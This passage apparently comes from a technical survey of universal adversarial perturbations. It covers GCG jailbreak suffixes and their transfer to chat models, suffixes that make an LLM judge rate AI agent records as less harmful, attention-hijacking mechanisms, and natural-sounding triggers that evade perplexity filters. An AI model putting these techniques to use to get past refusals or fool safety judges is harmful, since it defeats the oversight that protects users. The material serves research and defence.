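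A copying error is less likely, because the confidence figures printed beside the identical drops differ with length. Counting how often each model gave each label would show which explanation is right. If the more likely one is right, the 45-point drop depends more on the mix of labels in the test set than on damage to the model. A model that changes from always answering "same meaning" to always answering "different meaning" loses 45 points when 73% of the pairs have the same meaning, and none when half of them do.

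The protection from worked examples is also uneven. Soor and colleagues conclude that examples protect the unseen models. With four-token suffixes, the drop shrank in seven of the ten combinations of model and task, though by only 0.3 points in one, and grew in two. It had also grown on all five tasks with Qwen2-1.5B. Phi-1.5's full recovery on paraphrase detection may not be useful protection. With examples, both models scored 69% on that task without a suffix, so Phi-1.5 may have been giving every input the same label and continued to do so when the suffix was added.

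### The dispute over chat models

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 and reported that suffixes learned on a few open chat models also made other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answer requests they would normally refuse. If that held in general, anyone with a small open model could attack the large commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found inconsistent transfer across 13 open models.

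They learned three triggers for each of Zou and colleagues' best sets of surrogates, which combined Vicuna and Guanaco models. They then measured how much each trigger raised the share of harmful responses, using Llama-Guard, a model that labels responses as harmful or harmless. Some triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and some on Guanaco-7B. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

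Meade and colleagues link the difference to training. The Gemma, Llama2 and Starling models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour responses that people or another model rate more highly. Most of the susceptible models had only learned to imitate example answers. OpenChat-3.5-7B was an exception, since it resisted without preference optimisation for safety. Models from different developers also differ in many other ways.

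For a cleaner comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama2-7B to imitate responses from Llama2-7B-Chat. On five safety benchmarks without triggers, the copy gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time and the original never did. But triggers learned directly on the copy worked within the first few steps of the search, while the original was slow and difficult to attack. The copy had learned to refuse harmful requests but had gained very little of the original's resistance to triggers. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the original had more safety training of every kind, so the result doesn't show that preference optimisation in particular caused the difference.

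Learning triggers on the robust models didn't solve the transfer problem. Triggers learned on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, even though the two models are closely related. The failures of the 13B triggers are weak evidence about transfer, however, because those triggers barely worked on the model they were learned on. They raised its rate of harmful responses by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three hadn't produced a single harmful response by the end of a 24-hour search.

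The two sets of findings are compatible. Zou and colleagues showed that some triggers transfer, which is enough to worry a developer, but they didn't show how likely a new trigger is to work. Meade and colleagues argue that most runs of the search don't find triggers that transfer well, and that a trigger from one set of surrogates doesn't work on most other models. They don't deny that transferable triggers exist, and they reproduced some of the earlier results, including transfer to GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but caution that developers may have patched commercial models in the meantime.

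### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) treat transfer as well established and ask when it happens. For each of four open chat models, they produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 tests per model. Each suffix came from a search on a single request, so any success on other requests was a by-product.

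They compared these outcomes with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. The average activations for harmful requests minus those for harmless ones give a vector called the refusal direction. Earlier researchers had found that adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it suppresses refusals.

The best predictor of success was how far a suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction. A one-standard-deviation increase in that shift multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. How similar the two requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on every model. Shifts at right angles to the refusal direction also correlated with success when Ball and colleagues examined them alone, but their effect was smaller, and it changed sign on two models after they accounted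 for the other features.

These results are mostly about transfer between requests. Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes learned on Llama, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen than suffixes learned on Qwen worked on Llama. The size of the shift again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but transfer from Qwen to Llama succeeded too rarely for anything to predict it. One pair can't show that resistant models make better surrogates, and Meade and colleagues' failures with such models are evidence against a general rule.

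Measuring the main predictor, the shift, requires access to the target's activations. The shift is also closely related to the outcome it predicts, since a suffix that weakens a model's internal refusal signal should be expected to weaken its refusals. Two experiments suggest that the link is at least partly causal, though the effects were small. Rewording requests to lie closer to the refusal direction was associated with slightly lower success, with correlations of −0.08 and −0.18 on two models. Favouring suffixes with a larger shift during the search raised success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to at most 2.1% of the tests.

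### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

All the transferred text described so far was gibberish or close to it. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) instead followed each mathematics problem with an ordinary, unrelated sentence, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Many triggers leave doubt about whether the original label is still correct, but these sentences don't change the answer to the problem.

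The surrogate was DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than a model that reasons at length before answering. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o wrote candidate sentences, DeepSeek V3 attempted the altered problems, and a third model checked the answers. The sentences that caused the most trouble were then tried on stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1.

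Rajeev and colleagues report that the sentences raised the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300%, and that the one about cats more than doubled it. Taken literally, a rise of more than 300% means over four times as many errors, whereas The Decoder describes the error rate as tripling. Both figures are relative, so their practical significance depends on the starting error rate. If the rate triples from 1% to 3%, the model still solves 97% of the problems, but if it triples from 20% to 60%, the model solves only 40%.

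Misleading text that a small model writes for a specific problem can also fool much stronger models. In *Seirênes* (2026), a model trained on top of Qwen3-4B wrote one hint for each mathematics problem, and the hints misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash as well. They typically began with a valid step and then introduced a false one, such as an unjustified cancellation or an assumption of symmetry. The attack wasn't universal, because every problem got its own hint. The way of constructing false arguments carried over to the stronger models, though they still had to follow an argument to be fooled by it.

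### From one task to another

Soor and colleagues describe their suffixes as transferring across tasks, but they searched for the suffixes using all five tasks that they later tested on. The results show that one suffix can work on several tasks at once, which is useful to an attacker. To measure transfer to a new task, they would have had to leave a task out of the search.

Liu and colleagues did keep the tasks separate on Jev. Across 72 pairings of a suffix with a new dataset, the suffix flipped an average of 18% of the documents. That average depends heavily on the suffix learned on full scientific papers, which flipped 90–100% of the documents in five datasets and 45% of court decisions. Without its eight pairings, the average for the other eight suffixes is at most about 13%. In 51 of the 72 pairings, the suffix flipped less than a fifth of the documents.

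The strongest suffix almost always worked on five other datasets but flipped only half of the unseen scientific papers, even though it was learned on scientific papers. Length may be the reason, since the papers are far longer than the documents in those five datasets. A suffix strong enough to flip half of the long documents could be more than strong enough for short ones, while a search on short documents can stop at a much weaker suffix. The court decisions, which are nearly as long as the papers, fit this pattern. But the suffix was also less reliable on two datasets of short texts, the questions and the posts from a question-and-answer site, so length can't explain everything.

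The targets also differed. Suffixes learned elsewhere flipped an average of 45% of newsgroup posts, slightly more than the 42% flipped by the suffix learned on newsgroup posts. These posts seem to be easy to flip with almost anything, so testing only on them would overstate how well the suffixes transfer.

In a further test, the attack worked about as well when Liu and colleagues changed the documents but kept the questions the same. They took the text that made one benchmark's records of AI agents look safer and added it to records from the other benchmark. It lowered Jev's harm ratings there by 0.38, compared with 0.37 for the text learned on that benchmark.

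The nine tasks were also similar, despite their different subjects. Every search was for a suffix that would turn a correct "yes" into a "no", and eight of the nine suffixes contain a word for the negative answer. Liu and colleagues found that each answer type has its own trigger, so a suffix that works on yes-or-no questions about sport and chemistry may still fail when the developer asks Jev to choose from a list of named options.

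## Why does one fixed change affect so many inputs?

A fixed change can affect many inputs only if the model treats those inputs alike in some respect. For image classifiers, the best-tested explanation is that the boundaries between labels bend in the same directions around very different pictures. For text classifiers, the clearest cause is training data in which some words occur mostly with one label, so the model learns to rely on those words. Reading-comprehension and chat models need further explanations.

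### Gradients that point the same way

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at input i. A small perturbation v changes the loss there by about gᵢ·v. To find the direction with the largest effect over N inputs, fix the length of v at 1 and average the squares of these changes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i\cdot v)^2 = v^\top M v, \qquad M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top.$$

Here gᵢgᵢᵀ is a square table of numbers that holds every product of two entries of gᵢ. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Because M is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Any v of length 1 is a mixture c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … whose squared weights add up to 1, so

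$$v^\top M v = \sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2 \le \lambda_1.$$

The two sides are equal when v = u₁. The best direction is therefore the top eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ, and λ₁ is the average squared effect it achieves. Two invented pairs of gradients show why alignment matters:

| | Nearly aligned | Orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at input 1 | (0.96, 0.28) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient at input 2 | (0.96, −0.28) | (0, 1) |
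| Largest eigenvalue | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| An optimal shared direction | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Its effect on each input | 0.96 | 0.71 |

A separate direction for each input would have an effect of 1. Sharing one direction barely reduces that effect in the first case and reduces it by 29% in the second. With N mutually orthogonal gradients, an equal mixture has an effect of only 1/√N on each input. For 10,000 images that is 1%, so the attacker would need a vector 100 times as long to match the effect of separate directions.

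Squaring the effect removes its sign. If the gradients at two inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the largest eigenvalue is 1, but any v that raises the loss on one input lowers it on the other. The trigger searches avoid this problem by using the average gradient, which is zero here.

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) derives the eigenvector differently, by assuming that the loss curves by at most β. Moving a distance α along v then raises the loss by at least αg·v − βα²/2. With the best α for each input, this lower bound is (g·v)²/2β, and its average over the inputs again depends on M. The proof lets the size and sign of the step vary from input to input, so it establishes a universal direction but not quite a universal perturbation.

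One study tested fixed shifts on neural networks that correct errors in transmitted data. One decoder normally failed on about 1 message in 2,200. It failed on 1 in 1,700 with a random shift, 1 in 360 with a shift found by gradient ascent, and 1 in 150 with the leading eigenvector. The study also proves that the estimated eigenvector gets closer to the true one as the number of samples grows, and does so faster when the largest eigenvalue is well above the second largest. A dominant shared direction would help explain why attackers often need so few training inputs.

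### Boundaries that bend the same way

To look for shared directions in CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest change to each image that switches its label. This change points straight at the nearest boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation there. They then did what was in effect the eigenvector calculation above, using these vectors instead of gradients, and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of them. A random mixture of the top 100 directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random patterns not restricted to these directions and 85% for the learned pattern. Shared orientation therefore left much of the learned pattern's success unexplained.

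A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, found a stronger explanation in the curvature of the boundaries. Suppose every image lies one unit from its nearest boundary. If the boundaries are flat and all the vectors perpendicular to them lie in a space of m dimensions, the researchers prove that some v no longer than

$$\frac{\sqrt{em}}{\delta}$$

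changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. The √m appears because a random vector in m dimensions has only about 1/√m of its length in any given direction. If the boundaries instead curve around the images along m shared directions, with a curvature of at least κ, a length of

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

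is enough, and the attacker only has to add v. For m = 100, δ = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, the first limit is 82 units and the second is 1.8. Both are upper limits, so the first doesn't rule out short universal perturbations, but only the second guarantees them.

The second theorem also implies that random vectors from the curved directions should work as universal perturbations. The researchers measured curvature around 100 training images for LeNet, a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories, and drew random vectors from the most curved directions. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The original algorithm had a similar fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images, and vectors based on orientation alone did worse on the same network. Perturbations from the original algorithm also lay along highly curved directions, even though that algorithm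 ignores curvature. The most curved directions in LeNet partly coincided with those in a second network, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between models.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for directions that disturb a layer inside the network. The Jacobian J of a layer lists how fast each output changes with each pixel, so adding a small perturbation v to the image changes the layer's output by about Jv. They chose the v that produces the largest total change over a batch of images. If we measure both v and the change in output by ordinary (Euclidean) length, this v is the top eigenvector of the average of JᵀJ, which is the earlier result with J in place of a single gradient. They used other measures of size to suit a limit on how much each pixel can change.

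A fixed change computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 others, and one computed from 16 images fooled it on 56%. But the size of the disturbance to a layer's output is a poor guide to the fooling rate. Of the four VGG-19 layers with reported fooling rates, the one with the smallest maximum disturbance (785) gave the 60%, while layers with values of 1,275 and 3,064 gave 33% and 52%. A layer's output can evidently change a lot in ways that have little effect on later layers.

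Many of the patterns looked like edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all image networks learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts them all. That would explain why their perturbations transferred between networks, although Khrulkov and Oseledets did not test this directly. *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models* (Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text by searching for triggers that disturb hidden layers. When transferred between three transformer models, these triggers raised the fooling rate by an average of 9.3% over a baseline.

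### Perturbations as features

A universal perturbation may work because it contains something the network uses to recognise a category. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) describe a direction that looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. When they added it to a picture of a deer, the network classified the picture as a frog, and it did the same with most other pictures.

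To find such directions, they measured the curvature of the boundary between one category and all the others. Moving images either way along the most positively curved direction pushed more and more of them into that category. Moving them along the most negatively curved direction pushed them out of it. Getting the same effect both ways is evidence that the boundary is curved, because if it were flat, opposite steps should have opposite effects.

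Jetley and colleagues also found that a category's score is roughly a sum of two parts:

$$\text{score}(x) \approx G(\text{component of } x \text{ along } d) + H(\text{everything else}).$$

If this held exactly, adding the pattern d would change the score by an amount that depends only on how much of d the image already contains. If an image of a deer and an image of a lorry contained the same amount of d, their "frog" scores would rise by the same amount. In their experiments, the network also relied on these directions to classify ordinary images, so removing its sensitivity to them reduced its accuracy.

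This would explain why one perturbation makes a classifier give many images the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that those labels occupy large regions of the space of images. Both could be true, but only the first gives a reason to expect the particular pattern that Jetley and colleagues found for each category. However, the sum is an approximation, and Jetley and colleagues tested it along directions they had selected because those directions affected a category.

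### Words tied to a label

For text, the corresponding feature can be a single word. To create the SNLI inference data, people were given a photo caption and wrote one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it, and one that does neither. To contradict a caption about people in a park, someone may well write that nobody is there or that everyone is sleeping. A model can then learn to predict contradiction from the words "nobody" and "sleeping" without comparing the two sentences. Researchers call such accidental regularities dataset artefacts.

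Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word is tied to a label:

$$\text{PMI}(\textit{word}, \textit{label}) = \ln\frac{p(\textit{word}, \textit{label})}{p(\textit{word})\,p(\textit{label})}.$$

The fraction compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would if unrelated. Suppose a collection has 30,000 second sentences, 10,000 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in 600 of them, of which 540 are contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 0.018, while p(word) × p(label) is 0.02 × ⅓, or about 0.0067. The ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is 0.99. If "nobody" were spread evenly over the labels, the PMI would be zero.

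Rare words distort PMI. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, which is higher than the PMI of "nobody". Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of each word with each label. In the example, this lowers the PMI to about 0.76 for "nobody" and 0.01 for the rare word.

They ranked every word in SNLI this way and looked up the trigger words their gradient search had found. All ten trigger words for "contradicts" were in the top 3%, and "nobody" ranked first. Eight of the ten for "neither" were in the top 2%, but only five of the ten for "follows" were in the top 5%.

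This match could be a side effect, so Wallace and colleagues also tested high-ranking words chosen without a search. They put "no", "tv" or one other word with a very high PMI for "contradicts" in front of sentences that follow from the first. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%, nearly as low as with the words found by the search. For this task, counting words in the training data is almost enough to build the attack. Some of these words, such as "no", may also change the correct answer, but the drop caused by "tv" is harder to explain that way.

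#### Why few words produce "follows"

The triggers rarely made a model answer "follows". Wallace and colleagues suspect that models choose this answer when the two sentences share many words. A fixed word can't increase the overlap in every pair, because the first sentence varies. Copying words from each first sentence would increase it, but that change would no longer be universal.

Another, simpler explanation is that an added word, like "championship" in the earlier example, often supplies information that the first sentence lacks, so the model would be partly right to avoid "follows". Neither explanation has been tested directly. The word "mars", which Arockiaraj and colleagues found when searching for triggers that produce "follows", isn't clearly a counterexample, because their accuracy figure counts all wrong answers together and the model may have answered "contradicts".

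#### Sentiment and news

Outside inference tasks, trigger words are less closely linked to artefacts in the training data. Li and colleagues measured how often each trigger word's occurrences in the training texts came with the label it was meant to produce. For recurrent and convolutional networks, the share was close to 100%. In film reviews, for example, "appears" occurred 11 times and "Feels" 12 times, always with that label. But for a model built on self-attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine words, one trigger word was "mess", which had the intended label in only 1 of 30 occurrences.

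They also tried the five film-review words with the highest PMI as triggers. The success rates were 10–20% on the recurrent network, 10–50% on the convolutional one and zero on the self-attention model. They conclude that self-attention protects against artefacts. But the test is weak because they describe no correction for rare words, so the top five may be words that rarely appeared in the training data. The search still succeeded on 43% of reviews against the self-attention model, so it must have other weaknesses. That model also had only one self-attention layer, and the earlier DistilBERT results show that full transformers can be very vulnerable.

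### Shortcuts in reading comprehension

Reading comprehension has no fixed labels that words could be associated with, so Wallace and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each type of question and the four words on either side of the correct answer. "Because" had the highest PMI of the words before answers to "why" questions, and it was in the trigger for those questions. But other trigger words had low PMI, and "how", which was in the trigger for "who" questions, never occurred in the four words before an answer.

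They then built triggers from high-PMI words alone. For each type of question, they made 20 triggers, each with words drawn at random from the top ten by PMI and placed around the false answer. They kept the trigger that did best on average over five models. The table shows how often BiDAF returned the false answer. The last column shows the results for the triggers they had learned on two copies of BiDAF.

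| Question type | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With words found by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

Word association accounts for about half of the search's gain on "who" questions and for little or nothing on the others. PMI also ignores word order, which matters a lot for "why" questions. Shuffling the words around the false answer cut the success rate on "why" questions from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, but on "where" questions only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

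A second experiment suggests that the model had learned a shortcut. Earlier researchers had found that such models often give the same answer when a question is cut down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" becomes "When?". Wallace and colleagues shortened every question this way and added the triggers. BiDAF returned the false answer to 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. It had evidently learned to select a phrase of the right type, such as a date for "when", and the trigger supplied one among words that made the model much more likely to select it.

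The success rate was 96–100% when the question was shortened to a word such as "When?" and 32–43% with full questions, so the remaining words often led the model away from the trigger. The higher rate doesn't mean that the model ignores the rest of a normal question, because "When?" alone has no correct answer and any date in the paragraph would do. Testing the shortened question with the false answer, but without the rest of the trigger, would have shown how much those other words contributed.

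### Embeddings that models share

Many developers start from public word embeddings instead of training their own, so a weakness in those embeddings could appear in every model that uses them. To test this, Li and colleagues combined three architectures with four kinds of embedding and ran the usual gradient search on each model. They kept the pre-trained embeddings frozen during training. GloVe and FastText assign a fixed vector to each word, while BERT's vectors depend on the sentence. The table gives attack success rates.

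| Texts | Architecture | Own embeddings | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Recurrent | 53% | 43% | 85% | 43% |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Film reviews | Self-attention | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Yelp reviews | Recurrent | 55% | 81% | 58% | 16% |
| Yelp reviews | Convolutional | 100% | 91% | 100% | 24% |
| Yelp reviews | Self-attention | 15% | 97% | 98% | 10% |
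| News | Recurrent | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| News | Convolutional | 100% | 88% | 100% | 4% |
| News | Self-attention | 2% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

GloVe and FastText made the self-attention model far more vulnerable on both kinds of review but hardly changed its results on news. BERT lowered the attack's success rate in every case. Whether pre-trained embeddings raise vulnerability therefore depends on the embedding and the task.

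Li and colleagues don't explain the rise. One possibility is that the vectors a model learns from scratch for rare words barely change during training, so those words have little effect. Pre-trained vectors give rare words a meaning from the start, which would give the attacker a larger choice of effective words.

The researchers then tested triggers on other models and divided each success rate by that of a direct attack on the same model. Sharing an embedding mattered much more for Yelp reviews than for film reviews. For Yelp reviews, triggers from a recurrent network with FastText scored 0.80 and 0.42 on the other two architectures with FastText, but at most 0.20 on any model with GloVe. For film reviews, triggers from the same type of network scored at least 0.70 on every model with either embedding. Triggers rarely transferred well between BERT-based models and the rest.

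Yuan and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that architecture matters more than embeddings for transfer. They studied attacks computed separately for each text, which may explain the difference.

### What the model attends to before it answers

Chat models raise a different problem because the suffixes that overcome their refusals are mostly gibberish, with no obvious tie to a label. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how these suffixes act inside the model. They used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each from a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

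In a transformer, attention is the only step that carries information from one position in the text to another. After the user's message, the chat format adds a few fixed marker tokens, and the model's response begins right after them. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these marker tokens in every layer, nearly all of 1,000 previously successful attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped the attacks only occasionally.

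The researchers checked whether the suffix worked only by making the model open with a word of agreement and then carry on. They forced the response to begin with agreement and repeated the test. For most suffixes, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. For 300 requests, they paired a failed attack with a successful one, then copied the attention outputs at the final tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Together, these tests are good causal evidence that the attack works largely through those few positions.

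To measure a suffix's influence there, they split the attention output Y at the last position into contributions from different parts of the text. If Y_S is the contribution of the suffix, its dominance is

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S\cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. For example, if Y is (2, 0), with (1.8, 1) coming from the suffix and (0.2, −1) from the request, the suffix scores 0.9 and the request scores 0.1. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten attacks, and the request's contribution shrank. This suggests why one suffix can work on many requests. If most of what reaches the final tokens comes from the suffix, the model's internal state there will be similar whatever the user asked.

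More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47–0.62) in the layer that Ben-Tov and colleagues examined most closely, which they chose using separate requests. The relationship also held when they measured dominance only on attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. Still, a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained. The main analysis covers one small model and one kind of attack, though the correlation also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

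Subhash and colleagues had earlier found no conclusive evidence that DistilBERT's attention to triggers in film reviews is unusual. Their finding is compatible with the later result because they studied a classifier and measured attention weights, which leave out the size and direction of what each token contributes.

### A hypothesis about GPT-2

Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for triggers that steer the text GPT-2 generates. They hypothesized that a trigger acts like a vector in the region of embedding space that holds the texts the trigger was trained to produce. GPT-2 would then continue as if its input were a meaningful sentence on the same subject as those texts.

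In one study, researchers averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors for each sentence and used a program called UMAP to reduce the averages from 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250. The offensive trigger from Wallace and colleagues lay closer to its target texts, and to other racist texts, than to sentences on other subjects. Two other triggers, one against vaccination and one for a flat Earth, also lay near their target texts, but they were close to sentences supporting vaccination and a round Earth too. GPT-2 sometimes wrote such opposing sentences in response to these triggers. The vectors may therefore capture a trigger's subject better than its point of view.

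Dimension reduction can distort distances, and Subhash and colleagues warn that it may give an incomplete picture. The triggers also contain words about their subjects, which would place them near related texts anyway. Nobody tested whether moving a trigger's vector out of the region removed the trigger's effect, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

### Which explanations compete

Aligned gradients are compatible with all the other explanations because the alignment could have any of several causes. For example, if "nobody" is associated with the label "contradicts" in the training data, the gradients for many sentence pairs will favour "nobody". A word associated with a label is a feature in Jetley and colleagues' sense, as is a pattern that an image network associates with "frog". The attention results describe how a suffix acts, so they could hold regardless of what made the model vulnerable.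 Ben-Tov and colleagues connect these results with earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

The flat-boundary and curved-boundary explanations conflict more directly, since each is meant to account for the size of the same perturbations. The LeNet experiment supports curvature. For reading comprehension, one explanation is word association, and another is more complex shortcuts that involve question type and word order. The high-PMI triggers are evidence against word association as the main cause.

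The effects of training data and shared embeddings are harder to separate. If artefacts in the training data are the cause, a trigger should work on models trained on the same texts, whichever embeddings they use. If the embeddings are the cause, it should work on models that share them, even when those models were trained on other texts. Li and colleagues' film-review results fit the first prediction, and their Yelp results partly fit the second. But they compared only models trained on the same collection, so they did not test whether a trigger still works when the embeddings are the same and the training data differ.

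## Can universal perturbations be disguised, detected or trained away?

A defender who knows a trigger's exact words can block it with string matching. But an attacker who runs the search for triggers again will usually find different words that work about as well, so a lasting defence must also work against triggers nobody has seen yet. Researchers have tried filtering out suspicious inputs and changing the model so that triggers no longer work.

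### Detection by perplexity

Many triggers are gibberish, and a language model can measure how improbable a text is. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of these is P(x), the probability of the whole text x. Raina and colleagues tested a filter for their attacks on LLM judges that uses

$$\text{perp}(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x),$$

where |x| is the number of tokens. This is the logarithm of perplexity as most researchers define it, but both measures rank texts in the same order. The filter flags a text if perp(x) exceeds a threshold β. Raising β causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through.

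The test data contained every text twice, once as written and once with the universal phrase added. Precision P is the share of flagged texts that contain the phrase, and recall R is the share of texts with the phrase that the filter flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67, so the best scores, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.82, were only a modest improvement.

On balanced data, the filter flags a share a = R(1 − P)/P of the ordinary texts. If attackers alter only a share π of all texts, precision becomes

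$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,a}.$$

The last two columns of this table apply these formulas to Raina and colleagues' results, with π = 1%.

| Phrase | Precision | Recall | F1 | Ordinary texts flagged | Precision if 1% are attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, overall, two words | 53.9% | 98.8% | 0.70 | 85% | 1.2% |
| Summaries, overall, four words | 64.7% | 81.3% | 0.72 | 44% | 1.8% |
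| Summaries, consistency, four words | 67.9% | 81.9% | 0.74 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Dialogue, continuity, four words | 74.8% | 79.5% | 0.77 | 27% | 2.9% |
| Dialogue, overall, four words | 78.5% | 85.1% | 0.82 | 23% | 3.6% |

If 100 of 10,000 exam answers contained the phrase, a filter with the rates in the best row would catch 85 of them and wrongly flag about 2,300 honest answers. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of honest answers while still catching those 85. An exam board could raise β to reduce false alarms, but the filter would then miss more of the cheats.

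The formula averages over the whole text, which is part of the problem. Suppose an ordinary answer has 50 tokens with an average of 3, and the attacker adds four tokens of gibberish with an average of 10. The combined average is only 3.5, which a clumsy but honest writer might also reach. A filter that scored the last few words separately would dilute the phrase less.

Raina and colleagues learned their phrases without regard to the filter, so this was a test against fixed triggers. An attacker who knows about the filter can adapt by including it in the search:

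$$\min_{d}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\text{Loss}\big(\tilde y, f(x_i\oplus d)\big) + \lambda\,\text{perp}(x_i\oplus d)\Big].$$

The weight λ sets how much strength the attacker will give up for more plausible text.

### Triggers that read like ordinary text

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses an autoencoder trained on a billion words of English to generate the attack phrases. The autoencoder turns a list of random numbers n into a short phrase. The attacker puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to n, and moves n in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, the program projects n back to within a fixed distance of its starting point, because the generator may produce nonsense if n moves too far. Song and colleagues repeated this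 from 256 starting points and ranked the resulting phrases by the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times GPT-2's average loss per token, where lower is better.

The table compares eight-word triggers with those from Wallace and colleagues' search, on the same classifiers and test data.

| Task and correct label | No trigger | Natural trigger | Older search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
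| Film reviews, negative | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Inference, "follows" | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inference, "neither" | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Inference, "contradicts" | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

The natural triggers were weaker by at most 11 percentage points. The three-word trigger "combined energy efficiency" cut accuracy on negative reviews to 20%. The triggers also transferred to a BERT classifier, where accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

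The phrases look more ordinary by automatic measures. For the inference task, GPT-2 assigned them higher probability than the original sentences, so a perplexity filter would have little basis for flagging them. One grammar checker found errors in 21.9% of the words in the film-review triggers, compared with 28.1% for the older search. For inference, the rates were 8.3% and 20.8%. Song and colleagues did not test a filter, so they give no detection rates.

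People were harder to fool. When raters compared a natural trigger with one from the older search, they found the natural one more natural 78% of the time. When they judged texts one at a time, they accepted as natural only 44% of those with a natural trigger, compared with 23% of those with an older trigger and 83% of unaltered texts.

A readable trigger also has more meaning than gibberish, so it is more likely to change the correct answer. One of the inference triggers describes a man who drowned and died in hospital. With those words in front of the second sentence, a careful reader could easily change the label from "neither" to "contradicts". Song and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the film-review triggers but do not report asking anyone to relabel the altered texts.

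#### Keeping a claim's meaning

*Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) describes this problem in fact-checking. The model under attack, a transformer called RoBERTa, decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Of the 18 best one-word triggers found by an ordinary gradient search, 8 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody", which really do turn a supported claim into a refuted one.

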